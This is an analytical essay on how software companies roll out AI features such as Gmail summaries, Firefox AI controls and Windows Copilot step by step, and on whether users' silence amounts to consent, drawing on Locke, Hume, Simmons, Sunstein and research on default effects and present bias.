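# How the step-by-step rollout of AI features erodes the choice to decline them

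## How AI features arrive in software people already use

An AI feature is a function built on generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) that a company adds to a product with other uses. Examples include summaries in a mail service and a chatbot in a messaging app. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Mozilla and many smaller firms have added such features to operating systems, browsers, office programs and social networks that people had chosen for other reasons, often years earlier. Companies mostly add the features one at a time through updates, a pattern called incremental rollout, so users never face the whole change as one decision.

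How AI features arrive depends on how software is delivered. Someone who bought a word processor on a disc in the 1990s kept the same program until they bought another. A web service such as Gmail runs largely on the company's own computers, and the browser fetches the current version whenever somebody opens the page, so the company can replace that version for every user overnight. Installed software such as Windows or Firefox regularly checks the company's servers for updates, then downloads and installs them, often without prompting the user. Engineers can also ship a feature switched off and turn it on later from the server, which changes the program without a new installation. Microsoft's *How to get the latest Windows 11 innovations* (2023) describes this approach for a system with more than a billion users, with new features released continuously as each becomes ready. Security fixes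 come in the same updates, so a person who stops all updates to keep AI out also misses the fixes.

Companies add AI to software people already use partly for financial reasons. *Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) collected 90 screenshots and descriptions of AI-related changes in 53 interfaces, all in products that had previously worked without generative AI. It argues that technology companies built data centres for demand they expected but nobody could guarantee, and that interface design became one way to produce that demand. It names two further benefits to the companies: a widely used feature helps justify a higher price, and a visible one makes a firm look up to date. Microsoft raised the price of its consumer Microsoft 365 subscriptions in January 2025 when it added its AI assistant, Copilot. The researchers inferred these motives from interfaces and public statements,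 and their sample leans towards applications they use themselves. Still, their account is consistent with Microsoft's (2023) announcement of Copilot, which described building AI "into our most used and loved products". A new chatbot has to attract users one by one, whereas a button in Windows starts with an enormous audience, which will show in its usage figures.

There is also a better reason to turn features on by default. Most people do not look through their settings for things to turn on, so they may never benefit from a useful function that starts switched off. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* lists spam blocking among the jobs AI has long done in Gmail, and few people would want to be asked before it started.

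### An invented mail program

This example uses an invented mail program, though each of its parts resembles something on the market. One user has had her address there for twelve years, and her bank, her clients and her children's school all write to it. In March, an update adds a short summary above each long thread. In September, a second update adds suggested replies under each incoming message, and she can send one with a tap. The following spring, the company adds an agent, an AI model that takes actions such as clicking, sending or buying, rather than only producing text. The agent answers routine mail by itself. It confirms appointments, turns down sales pitches and files copies in a folder.

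The mail company rents a model from an AI developer, builds the features on top of it and writes its standing instructions, such as how long a summary may be and which messages the agent may answer. A company that does this is called the operator.

The company could have introduced each update in several ways. Under opt-in, the feature stays off until she agrees to it. Under opt-out, the feature is default-on, meaning it is active for everyone until they turn it off. The company could also have used an active choice, which has no default, and required her to click a button for summaries or one for no summaries before she could reach her inbox.

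Suppose all three features were turned on by default, each with its own setting. She now has a program that reads her mail and answers some of it in her name, and nobody has asked her whether she wanted one.

### What "on by default" can mean

When people say an AI feature has arrived in software, they can mean at least four different things. The feature may be shown as a button or menu entry. It may be enabled, so that it works at the first click with no further agreement. It may run without being asked. It may use a person's data, even if that person never uses the feature.

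Real products separate these. Firefox shows a button that suggests tabs for a group, but the AI model behind it does not download until someone uses the feature. Gmail's Help Me Write, which HotHardware's *Billions Of Gmail Users Have A Decision To Make* (2026) lists among the features that went to everyone, is enabled but drafts nothing until the user asks. Gmail's AI Overviews run without being asked. In *How to turn off Gemini in Gmail*, Ellis (2026) describes planning to ignore Gemini, Google's AI model and assistant, and then finding that it summarised emails without any prompt. Meta's image generator, Muse Image, provided an unusually clear example of the use of data in July 2026. *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* (Veiga, 2026) reported that it automatically made photos on all public Instagram accounts usable as references for new images. Account holders who never opened the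 tool could still supply material for it unless they found the setting to opt out.

When people confuse these meanings, they get into arguments that neither side can win. Firefox is the best-documented example. In November 2025, Mozilla said its AI plans for the browser were fully opt-in, according to The Hacker News' *Disable Generative AI Features* (2026). After a backlash in December, the Firefox developer Jake Archibald repeated the promise but conceded that people might disagree about whether a toolbar button that appears by default breaks it, as AlternativeTo's *After backlash over Firefox AI plans* (2025) reported.

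Accounts differed on whether Firefox's AI features were on by default. In a Mozilla support forum thread titled *AI features seem to be opt-out instead of opt-in*, a longtime user complained that an update had turned AI on and that blocking it required a visit to the settings. A reply said that the default state was "Available", and that this "literally means opt-in". Mozilla's help page, *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls*, defines "Available" as meaning that a person sees the feature and can use it, "Enabled" as meaning that the person has opted in, and "Blocked" as meaning that the person can neither see nor use it. Privacy Guides' *Firefox 148 Releases with Promised AI Killswitch Feature* (2026) described the features as "blocked by default", which under Mozilla's definition would mean that users could not see them.

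A Mastodon thread from February 2026, *AI Controls (formerly 'kill switch') are landing in today's Firefox Nightly*, shows more clearly what the disagreement is about. A developer posting from the account for Firefox's web developers explained that they mostly avoided the word "opt-in" because people define it differently. A user called this nonsense, then looked at the screens and granted that the tab suggestions were opt-in, but had not agreed to having AI in the browser in the first place. The developer accepted that using the AI was opt-in but "the offer of using & downloading it isn't".

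By the definition above, the developer was right that the features are not on by default, and the user was right that the buttons are. They still disagree about whether a company needs permission even to offer a feature. The user proposed a pop-up at the update with two buttons, "activate" and "dismiss", which is close to an active choice. The developer, who admitted to guessing a little, worried that people would dismiss it out of dislike for AI and lose a feature they would have valued, such as translation. That worry is reasonable for a button, but it carries less weight for a function that has already read people's mail by the time they object.

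Declining an AI feature is also different from declining to let a company train its models on one's data. Software has to process a message to summarise it, but the company need not keep that message for training. According to HotHardware, Google has said that it does not train Gemini on users' emails. A Gmail user who believes this has no training to opt out of, but still gets the summaries. Someone who switches off training in another product will usually find the AI buttons still there. *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says people "should always be able to opt out" of training, whereas getting rid of the features would "really be nice". This report is about declining the features themselves, since those are what an incremental rollout puts in front of people. Training settings are relevant mainly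 as evidence of how companies respond when users decline something.

### The main rollouts, 2023 to 2026

On 21 September 2023, Microsoft announced that Copilot would begin reaching Windows 11 on 26 September as part of a free update. The update had more than 150 new features, some of them AI functions in familiar programs such as Paint and Photos. A separate Copilot for Microsoft 365, the company's office suite, followed for enterprise customers on 1 November.

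AI buttons then spread quickly through everyday software. Beignon and colleagues began to notice them in early 2024 and collected examples systematically from that September. By then WhatsApp's search bar, which people had used to find contacts and conversations, also led to Meta's assistant. Snapchat kept its assistant at the top of the chat list, and users could not remove it. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones came with Gemini built in, and a long press of the power button opened it.

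Google added more Gemini features to Gmail in January 2026, when the service had 3 billion users by Google's count. Everyone got AI Overviews, Help Me Write and suggested replies, while a fuller "AI Inbox" stayed in limited release. On 19 February Barnes (2026), Google's vice-president for Gmail, announced that some of the new features were coming to business users, starting with customers in an early-access group. Ellis reported that in mid-November Google was still extending them to more users of Workspace, its office suite.

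Mozilla released its AI controls with Firefox 148, which Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* scheduled for 24 February 2026.

Companies have also withdrawn features. Meta withdrew the Instagram function on 10 July 2026, less than a week after launch, saying that it had "missed the mark". Microsoft is cutting back Copilot in Windows 11. It disabled an "Ask Copilot" feature in the taskbar to "incorporate feedback", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft disables Windows 11's new "Ask Copilot" Taskbar feature*. In October, Miranda (2026) reported in *Microsoft recula con la IA en Windows 11* that Microsoft, which had promised fewer AI integrations, would remove eight Copilot functions from File Explorer. The company also plans to make Copilot in the Windows search box an optional extra. TechRadar's *Microsoft plans two big interface changes for Windows 11* found users sceptical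 even of that change; one complaint was that "opt-in always becomes opt-out later".

### The off switches that exist now

Firefox has the most complete one. A single setting, "Block AI enhancements", hides the browser's generative AI features, covers those that Mozilla adds later, and stays in place across updates. A setting with that reach is a master switch. People can turn it on and still keep one feature, such as translation. Mozilla's *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox* confirmed in September 2026 that the switch was still there. It has edges, though. It leaves out older machine learning that ranks or classifies, and it does not stop browser extensions from calling outside AI services. Enzor-DeMeo (2026), in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, an essay by Mozilla's chief executive, observes that AI has no agreed definition, so somebody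 has to decide what such a switch covers. (About 1% of users turned everything off in the months after launch, by the same account.)

Microsoft's browser, Edge, had no equivalent in spring 2026. Pureinfotech's *Firefox makes turning off AI easy, something Edge doesn’t yet* found that Edge's AI settings were spread over several pages and that users could only partly disable some features. In October, Microsoft was testing a switch for the AI that runs on the user's device, but *Microsoft may finally let you turn off some of Edge’s AI* (Vivek, 2026) could not establish exactly what the switch turned off.

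Windows 11 users can uninstall the Copilot app. Recall, which saves snapshots of activity on some newer PCs, stays off unless the owner accepts it during set-up. But Morgan warns in *How to remove AI from your life*, a guide that the British consumer group Which? published on 1 October 2026, that it is easy to agree without realising what Recall does. People with personal accounts can turn Copilot off in Word, Excel and PowerPoint by unticking a box, and must do so in each program on each device. People who sign in through an employer or school may not see the box, because the organisation controls the setting.

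Gmail has no switch for Gemini alone. People usually remove it by turning off "smart features", which also turns off the sorting of mail into tabs, the suggested text and the cards with travel and parcel details, several of which are older than Gemini. The Gemini icon stays in the inbox and returns an error when someone types to it. Kenney (2026) writes in *How To Turn Off Gemini In Gmail In Your Google Account* that one setting covers Gmail, Docs and Drive, but Chrome and Google Photos need their own. Jackson (2026) writes in *Google Left AI Surveillance Switched On in Your Gmail*, a lawyer's newsletter, that smart features are on by default in the United States and off by default in Europe, the United Kingdom, Japan and Switzerland.

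## What makes a choice to decline a real one

An off switch lets people refuse an AI feature, but many never touch it. Companies often treat this inaction as agreement, though its meaning is not obvious. Philosophers call consent inferred from silence or continued use "tacit consent", and they have argued about it for more than three centuries, mainly over whether citizens have agreed to obey their governments. With both governments and AI features, hardly anyone explicitly agreed to the present arrangement, leaving is difficult, and the party claiming consent benefits from it.

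### Does staying count as agreeing?

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke held that only a person's own consent can put them under a government, so he had to explain how people who had never said anything could have consented. He argued that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory consents to its laws, whether they own land there, lodge for a week or merely travel on the highway. A mail company could argue in the same way that anyone who opens the inbox accepts the program as it now stands. But Locke thought this kind of consent was weaker than express consent. It lasts only as long as the enjoyment does, so a landowner who sells the land may join another country. Even on his view, a user who stays has accepted the rules only until she leaves, which does not help her much if leaving is hard.

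The best-known reply is in Hume's *Of the Original Contract* (1748). Hume argued that staying in a country can express consent only when a person believes that the matter depends on their choice. He added that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages cannot freely choose to leave. He compared this to saying that a man consents to a ship captain's authority by staying on board, even though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left.

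The point about belief applies directly to software, because someone who doesn't know she can turn summaries off is not choosing to keep them. The ship comparison fits less well, since people can change mail provider without risking their lives, and the woman with the invented mail program chose it knowingly. But she chose the program as it was twelve years ago. Hume thought the truest case of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and its laws. By that measure, someone who opens an account today after reading about the agent has agreed to more than the customer who has been there since the start.

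### When silence does count

Silence can be a valid way of consenting. The philosopher A. John Simmons explained when it is, first in a 1976 article, "Tacit Consent and Political Obligation", and then in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). In his example, the chairman at a board meeting announces that next week's compulsory meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, the members have consented, and they are as fully bound as if they had agreed by a show of hands.

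Simmons gives five conditions for reading silence this way. To test the mail program against them, suppose the company announced its agent in a banner above the inbox, "We now answer routine mail for you", with a button marked "Got it" and an off switch somewhere in the settings.

1. **The situation must clearly call for consent, and the person must be aware of this.** The banner reports a change and asks nothing. Clicking "Got it" confirms that she has seen the message, if that. The update fails.
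2. **There must be a definite and reasonable period for objecting, and the person must know how to object.** She can open her settings on any day she likes, but the banner does not mention the switch, and the agent may have answered several people before she finds it. The update fails here too, though two weeks' notice and a link would mend it.
3. **The person must know when the time for objecting ends.** There is no deadline. That looks generous, since she can always change her mind, but it also means that her silence on any given day has no settled meaning. She may be thinking it over, or she may have been on holiday. In the boardroom, the chairman moves to the next item and everyone knows that the matter is closed.
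4. **Objecting must be reasonably easy.** Simmons imagines a board whose members can object only by turning a perfect back handspring. One switch in the settings is nothing like that, and the update passes.
5. **Objecting must not have extremely bad consequences for the person.** If she turns the agent off, she loses the agent and nothing else, so the update passes. It would be different if she could refuse only by closing her account, and with it the address that her bank, her clients and the school use. Simmons holds that silence means nothing on a board whose members must resign and forfeit their benefits in order to object. Missing a lift to the station, on the other hand, would not be serious enough.

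So the update fails as communication. The company could fix most of the problem with one decent message, but not all of it, because a company with millions of users cannot tell who read the banner, whereas a chairman can see whether a board member has fallen asleep. Simmons says the conditions no longer matter if the person later confirms that her silence meant yes, so a mail program could remedy this by asking her after a month whether to keep the agent.

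Simmons separates giving consent from doing something that suggests one would have given it. The company might argue that most users like the agent and would have agreed if asked, and it may well be right, but that would not mean they had consented. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, a summary of the 1976 article, describes his related distinction between consent as an attitude of approval and consent as an act. If someone takes a neighbour's car without asking, the neighbour has not lent it, even if he would gladly have done so. Simmons insists on the act because consent is supposed to protect people from taking on commitments unknowingly, and it cannot do so if they can give it by accident.

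Other accounts make it easier for a company to claim consent. Joseph Raz, another philosopher, thought that Simmons demanded too much. *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent* gives the example of a visitor who reads that everyone who enters a park must obey certain rules, then goes in to enjoy herself, with no thought of taking on an obligation. For Raz, it is enough that a person acts in the belief that her act will change what someone else may or must do, and that it will do so because she believes this, in a way that onlookers would also understand. Raz's account is the most promising defence of the familiar line "by continuing to use this service, you agree". But it still requires a belief, and a user who has not read the line does not have one. *Tacit consent and political legitimacy* (Cíbik, 2022) goes further and treats tacit consent to a political system as the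 absence of active dissent. Applied unchanged to software, this would mean that nearly everybody had consented to nearly every update, including people who had never heard of it.

### Alternatives a person could accept

A company could meet the conditions about communication and still leave people with little to choose from. Suppose the mail company explains the agent clearly, allows a month for objections and provides a large "No" button, but pressing it closes the account. Simmons's last condition covers this only if losing the account is an extreme loss. Work on voluntariness examines the quality of a person's other options more closely.

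Olsaretti (2008) argues in *The Concept of Voluntariness* that a choice is not voluntary if a person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative, where what is acceptable depends on an objective standard of well-being. Two of Olsaretti's examples, which Colburn (2008) retells in a paper also called *The Concept of Voluntariness*, show how voluntariness differs from freedom. Daisy lives in a city in the middle of a desert and wants to leave, but would die on the way. She is free to go because nobody stops her, but she does not stay voluntarily. Wendy lives behind a fence that she could never get through, but she is happy in her city and would stay anyway, so she stays voluntarily even though she is not free to leave. Whether a choice is voluntary therefore depends on the person's reason for it, which a settings page does not show. If two people keep AI summaries that they cannot turn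 off, one may do so because she likes them and the other because she has no acceptable alternative.

Colburn adds that beliefs about the options matter as much as the options. In his example, a bank manager named Hilda opens a safe at gunpoint without knowing that the gun is empty. She had an acceptable alternative, but she acted because she thought she had none, so her choice was not voluntary. A user who wrongly believes that turning off the agent will delete her mail is in a milder version of the same position.

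This standard is very demanding. *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* (Bornschein 2022) gives going without food, water or shelter as Olsaretti's example of an unacceptable alternative. Colburn requires a loss that it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to bear, and he denies that an option becomes unacceptable just because another is far better. Losing an email account is seldom that bad, so the theory, taken strictly, makes almost every decision to put up with an AI feature voluntary. But Olsaretti is asking when people should bear the consequences of their choices, which is a more serious question than whether a company may say that its customers agreed. For the company's claim, it seems reasonable to count a smaller loss as unacceptable.

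Bornschein objects that if libertarians refused to enforce any contract that someone entered for lack of an acceptable alternative, the very poor would find it harder to make contracts at all, and so to escape poverty. A ban on take-it-or-leave-it terms could similarly deprive people of a free service they rely on. People's lack of good alternatives is a reason to give them better ones, but it may not be a reason to withdraw the offer.

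Raz treated the question as one of autonomy, which is roughly a life that a person leads on their own terms. Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, list his three conditions: suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, discusses Raz's example of a man who has fallen into a pit and can make only trivial choices. A mail program gives its user choices of this sort if it lets her pick a friendly, formal or brief tone for the agent's replies but does not let her turn the agent off. Raz's full test requires options that let people exercise their capacities throughout life and also decline to develop any of them.

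For most people, no mail setting matters that much. But Wall argues that some options are vital to particular people because of what they have already built. His example is a man who has organised his life around a family farm and loses it to market pressure. A translator who has spent years writing every letter to her clients herself might feel something similar about an agent. Wall adds that an interest in keeping an option does not by itself oblige others to provide it, since doing so may burden them too much. The translator has good reason to want an off switch, which costs the company little, but she has a much weaker case for having the company maintain the 2014 program for ever.

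In American contract law, the phrase "absence of meaningful choice" covers both knowledge and alternatives. It comes from the D.C. Circuit's *Ora Lee Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Company* (1965). Williams had bought household goods from the store on instalments since 1957. An obscure clause spread each payment over everything she had bought, so she owed something on every item until she had paid for them all. In April 1962, with $164 still to pay, she bought a stereo for $514.95. The store knew she was supporting herself and seven children on $218 a month. She soon fell behind, and the store tried to take back everything she had bought since December 1957.

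The appeals court held that judges may refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract, which it described as one where one party lacked a meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favoured the other. To decide whether a choice was meaningful, a court should consider the parties' bargaining power and whether the buyer had a fair chance to understand the terms, or whether fine print hid them. The court sent the case back for factual findings without deciding whether this contract was unconscionable. Judge Danaher dissented, remarking that Williams seemed to have known exactly where she stood.

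A free email summary is very different from a repossessed bed, and the court required unfair terms as well as limited choice. But the clause let one more purchase put more than four years of earlier purchases at risk, and a new feature would do something similar if refusing it meant a user lost twelve years of mail.

### The case for defaults

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler have given the best-known reasons to think that features a company turns on by itself are not always objectionable. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003), they imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. Something has to come first, so the director could arrange the food to make the customers best off, arrange it at random, try to make them as fat as possible, or give them what they would have chosen on their own.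 The last option sounds the most respectful, but it is hard to carry out when what customers choose depends on the arrangement.

The mail company is in the same position, because summaries have to be either on or off when the update arrives. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that whoever sets a default should try to improve the lives of the people it affects and make it easy for them to choose otherwise. They call this libertarian paternalism. Their main example is a retirement plan that enrols employees automatically and lets them leave, which greatly increases enrolment. Sunstein describes many of their proposals as "one-click paternalism" in a blog post, *Libertarian Paternalism and the “Yeah, Whatever” Heuristic*.

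Sunstein doubts that asking for an active choice always solves the problem. In *Behaviorally Informed Health Policy?*, Sunstein (2015) points out that people may prefer not to choose, because they are busy, fear a mistake or do not want the responsibility. A man checking his inbox for the time of a hospital appointment does not want a questionnaire about summaries. Forcing people to choose overrides the preference not to choose, supposedly for their own good, so it is paternalistic too. In *Deciding by Default*, Sunstein argues that people would quickly be overwhelmed if every product insisted on active choices. Sunstein (2014), in *Choosing Not to Choose*, therefore weighs the burden of making decisions against the harm of getting them wrong. He also suggests a compromise, "simplified active choosing", which asks people whether they want to choose or would rather have the default, and which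 the mail program could offer with two buttons.

This is a good argument, and it shows that a default isn't disrespectful just because nobody asked for it. But it depends on the default serving the user and being easy to turn off. Sunstein and Thaler say planners should aim to improve the chooser's welfare, whereas a company may turn on summaries to raise its usage figures. They expect competition to limit what the cafeteria director can do, but concede that it sometimes leaves the director a lot of freedom.

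An easy exit keeps users free to turn the agent off, but those who leave it on haven't necessarily decided to. Sunstein distinguishes choosing not to choose, which hands the decision to someone else, from simply not choosing, as when a person procrastinates. A user who leaves the agent on may be doing either. In the blog post, Sunstein accepts that many people stick with a default even when changing it is "ridiculously simple", out of inertia or because they take it as a recommendation.

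Daniel Hausman and Welch distinguish freedom from autonomy in "To Nudge or Not to Nudge" (2010, quoted in Collins 2018, *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*). Freedom concerns which alternatives a person can choose, and autonomy concerns how far she controls her own evaluation of them. A default barely affects her freedom but may still reduce her autonomy, because it relies on her inattention and gives her no reasons. Hausman and Welch compare a seat-belt law with a hypothetical subliminal message that makes people brush their teeth. The law is more coercive, but the driver knows what is happening and decides to comply.

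They also concede that shaping people's choices is permissible where it is unavoidable, that some measures, such as cooling-off periods and mandatory choices, offset people's weaknesses without pushing them towards an answer, and that it matters whether a person would have chosen just as badly without the design. Their remaining objection is that deliberate shaping imposes one agent's will on another. Since they accept unavoidable shaping, they cannot object to the mail company's having a default, only to its reasons for picking this one. If summaries are on because testers found them useful, the company can tell users so in the banner, but it would be awkward to tell them that summaries are on to raise the quarterly usage figure.

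If leaving a feature on does not count as agreeing to it, then a website owner whose platform opted out of AI training for them has not refused either. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) looked at websites that opt out of AI training and found that platforms' defaults accounted for between 15% and 78% of the opt-outs. Agreement and refusal still differ, because a company needs permission to do certain things but not to refrain from doing them.

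### Why a font menu needs no permission

Most software changes don't require users' consent. Companies add font menus without asking, and meeting Simmons's conditions for every new font would be impractical. His 1976 article defines consent as giving someone a special right to act where normally only the consenter is free to act. A font menu is part of the company's own program, so the company needs no such right from users to add one. An AI feature needs consent to the extent that it acts where normally only the user is free to act.

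Spam filters and search read a user's mail and few people object, so processing her data can't be the only thing that makes a feature hers to decline. It matters whether the feature uses her data beyond the purpose she provided it for. A summary of an email thread, shown only to her, barely does. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models, describes a clearer case. In July 2025 an update automatically gave Gemini access to data from people's phone, messages and WhatsApp, "whether your Gemini Apps Activity is on or off". Someone who had turned that setting off could reasonably have thought she had already declined this access.

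Features that act for the user matter more than those that only suggest. When an AI agent confirms an appointment for Thursday, it gives the user an obligation that normally only she could have taken on, and the client who receives the message thinks she wrote it. A suggested reply does neither until she taps it. Actions can also be harder to undo. She can hide a summary and find the thread underneath unchanged, but she cannot unsend a message to a client who has since gone elsewhere.

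The three updates call for different treatment. Summaries and suggested replies can reasonably be on by default, provided that the company says so and she can easily turn them off. The agent needs her clear consent before it sends anything. A button that does nothing until someone clicks it is similar to the font menu, so the Firefox developer has a stronger case than the user who objected to the mere offer of AI. That user may have other good reasons to dislike the button, but lack of consent is a weak one.

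### Four tests

When a feature needs a person's agreement, or she wants to be rid of it, her choice is meaningful if she knows about it, can decline without undue burden, has an acceptable alternative and can count on her refusal to last. She needs all four, because an easy, permanent off switch doesn't help someone who has never heard of it. Each condition is a matter of degree, and it makes sense to apply them more strictly the more a feature does on her behalf.

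**Knowledge.** She has to know that the feature is there, what it does and that she can refuse it. This covers Hume's point about belief and most of what Simmons requires. Publishing a notice is not enough if hardly anyone reads it, so a fair check would be to ask ordinary users, a week after the update, what changed and how to turn it off. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of complaints on social media, quotes a user who had "just found out" that an email feature required access to all their emails for AI training, and who said the provider had enabled it by default "without telling me". The user may be wrong about the training, but they had not knowingly agreed to the feature.

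The **cost** of declining includes the time it takes to find and change the setting, and the loss of whatever else disappears with the feature. Counting clicks misses that loss, such as the sorted tabs that go when someone turns off Gmail's smart features. When companies argue that people can always opt out, it is fair to hold them to Sunstein and Thaler's own standard, that opting out should have only a trivial cost.

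**Alternative.** If she refuses, she must still have an option she could reasonably live with. The simplest is the same product without the feature. Beignon and colleagues found that the exercise app Strava did not offer this when it introduced AI comments on people's activities, so the only way to refuse the comments was to leave. A rival product also counts if she can actually move to it. *Examining the relationship between user agency and dark patterns* (Dayvyd, 2026) describes how hard moving is for professionals who use Adobe's design software, because their files, colleagues and employers' requirements tie them to it. Under this test, a person's alternatives can count as poor even if she does not face ruin, which is a lower threshold than Olsaretti's theory sets.

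**Durability.** Simmons does not require durability, because his board meeting happens once. Software changes every month, so a refusal has to stay in force after an update, on a new phone and when the feature is renamed. Beignon and colleagues found that turning off an AI feature in Google Play was not permanent. A complaint in *Move Fast and Mend Things* accuses companies of using updates to switch permissions back on "no matter what your settings were before". Accepting one feature should not count as accepting later ones, since someone who accepted summaries in March has said nothing about an agent that writes to her clients. The company may fairly point out that next year's agent will be better than the one she turned down, but it can tell her this once and leave the agent off.

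## Why most people keep the setting they are given

People are more likely to end up with an option when someone has selected it for them in advance, which is called the default effect. Researchers measured it in insurance, pensions and organ donation long before companies began adding AI to email programs. A company therefore has good reason to expect that a feature switched on by an update will mostly stay on, even among people who would never have looked for it.

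The best-known example comes from American workplace pensions. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large company where new employees had to sign up if they wanted to join the retirement plan. In April 1998 the company began to enrol them automatically, paying 3% of their wages into a low-risk money market fund. They could change the rate, pick another fund or leave the plan at any time. Participation was 49% among employees hired in the year before the change and 86% among those hired in the year after it, measured at similar lengths of service.

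Many of the automatically enrolled employees also kept both the 3% rate and the fund, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen. Madrian and Shea attributed this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the company's choice as investment advice. The study did not randomly assign employees to the two groups, but it is hard to think of anything else that would suddenly have made that combination so popular.

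Deciding about a pension is harder than deciding about email summaries, so people have more reason to leave the decision to somebody else, even though a pension matters far more and we might expect them to give it more thought.

### Effort, advice and the starting point

In *Partitioning Default Effects* (2011), Dinner, Johnson and colleagues distinguish three reasons people keep a default. The first is effort, both in changing the setting and in deciding what one wants. The second is implied endorsement, where people assume that whoever chose the default is recommending it. The third is reference dependence, where people treat the default as something they already have and judge the alternative by what they would give up to get it.

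To explain reference dependence, the researchers used an account of memory called query theory. According to this theory, people decide by thinking of reasons for one option and then for the other, and the reasons they think of first make the later ones harder to recall. The reasons for the default come first. Someone whose mail program already writes summaries may start with the time the summaries save and only then think, less fully, about the mistakes, while someone invited to turn summaries on may start with the mistakes.

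The researchers tested this with light bulbs. Participants imagined that a contractor had just finished work on their home and fitted 18 bulbs, either incandescent bulbs costing $9 in total or efficient fluorescent bulbs costing $54. The contractor offered to swap them without charging for labour. Among 190 adults, 44% chose incandescent bulbs when those were already in place, compared with 20% when the fluorescent bulbs were.

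Before choosing, participants wrote down their thoughts. They tended to list more advantages of the bulbs already in place, and to list them earlier, and these differences statistically accounted for the default effect. Participants who agreed that they had done what the contractor seemed to want, or had taken the easier option, were no more likely than others to keep the default.

In a second experiment, with 126 people, the researchers timed the decision. Those who decided quickly kept the default 57% of the time and those who took longer kept it 62%, a difference that could easily be chance. In a third, also with 126 people, the researchers controlled the order in which participants listed their reasons. When people began with the case for the bulbs already in place, the default changed the share choosing each type by 39 percentage points. When they began with the case for the other bulbs,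 the difference was only 7 points and not statistically significant. This is the best evidence of the three for reference dependence, because the researchers changed people's thoughts instead of only recording them.

Effort had little chance to matter in the experiments, though, because participants only had to tell an imaginary contractor what they wanted. People may also fail to notice, or prefer not to admit, that they followed somebody's advice. Dinner and colleagues expect effort to matter most where it is hard to form a preference, endorsement where a choice has social significance, and reference dependence where people know little about the options. A newly released AI feature is unfamiliar to most users, and judging it and finding its setting takes some work, so both effort and reference dependence could have strong effects.

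People probably also keep a default because they take it as a recommendation. Tannenbaum, in *A Reasons-based Framework for Understanding Default Effects*, reports that people seem more likely to keep a default that enrols them in something than one that leaves them out. He attributes the difference to what people infer from each. Many features start switched off for no particular reason, but a company that turns one on for everybody presumably thinks well of it.

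The remedy also depends on why people keep the default. If they keep AI summaries because the setting is hard to find, the company can move it somewhere more visible. If they think the company is recommending summaries, the company can tell them that the default is not a recommendation. Neither step would do much for people who think of the benefits first because the summaries are already on.

Defaults might influence people less if they had more time to decide. In a series of experiments reported in *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) found that defaults favouring an action had a larger effect when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. A person who closes a banner to get to her inbox is deciding quickly, and may not be making a decision at all.

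### Why people put off a change they want

Some people leave a feature on for months even though they know they want it gone. A little laziness is enough to cause this, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose the user of the invented mail program dislikes the summaries. Turning them off would take her two minutes. Scrolling past them takes her 12 seconds a week, which adds up to more than ten minutes over a year, so she would save time by turning them off.

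Let c be the effort a user needs to opt out, v the value she loses by waiting another week, and β (beta) the weight she gives to anything that happens after today. If β is 1, next week's effort counts as much as today's, and if β is 0.5, it counts half as much. Economists call a β below 1 present bias.

Opting out today costs her c. Opting out next week costs the same effort plus another week of summaries, but both come later, so from today's point of view the total is βc + βv. She therefore acts today only if c is no greater than βc + βv, which rearranges to:

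c(1 − β) ≤ βv

With c = 2, v = 0.2 and β = 0.5, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.1, so she decides to turn the summaries off next week. The numbers are the same the next week, so she puts it off again. She can go on like this indefinitely, each time expecting to act the week after. If β were 1, the left side would be zero and she would turn them off at once.

She postpones even if her present bias is mild. With β at 0.9, the left side of the rule is 0.2 and the right side is 0.18. At 0.5 the rule reduces to c ≤ v, so she would act only if the company cut the job to 12 seconds or the summaries began to waste two minutes a week.

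She keeps postponing because she believes she will act next week. If she knew herself better, she would compare acting today with a much longer wait. By the formula, a ten-week delay feels exactly as bad to her as spending two minutes now, so she would not knowingly accept a longer one.

A deadline would also help. If the off switch were going to disappear on Friday, she would weigh two minutes of effort against a year of summaries, which she counts as 5.2 minutes even after discounting, and she would act. Simmons wanted a deadline so that silence would have a clear meaning, but a deadline also gets people to do what they already intended. An active choice helps in a similar way, because the question is already on the screen and answering it takes one click, so there is little to put off.

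### When people forget about the setting

The calculation assumes that she reconsiders the summaries every week, but she may forget about them. The best evidence on this comes from search engines. They are more like an AI feature than pensions are, because they are free, people use them daily and anyone can change the default in about a minute.

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with American desktop users recruited in March and April 2024. A browser extension recorded which search engine they used for the next two months, and 1,461 participants kept it installed to the end. About 96% of them used Google at the start, and the rest used Microsoft's Bing.

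The researchers asked one randomly chosen group which search engine they wanted as their default and showed them how to set it. Only 1.2% of the Google users in this group switched to Bing, even though over half of the Google users in the study had said they used Google partly because it came with their browser. Among the Bing users, who were far fewer, 14% switched to Google.

The researchers offered another group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. They gave the group no further payment or instructions after that. Participants were free to go back to Google, and they had just learned how to change the setting. Among those who had switched, Bing's share of searches was still 66% after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months.

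In an exit survey of people who had stayed with Bing, 38% said they preferred it, but 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that switching was too much effort.

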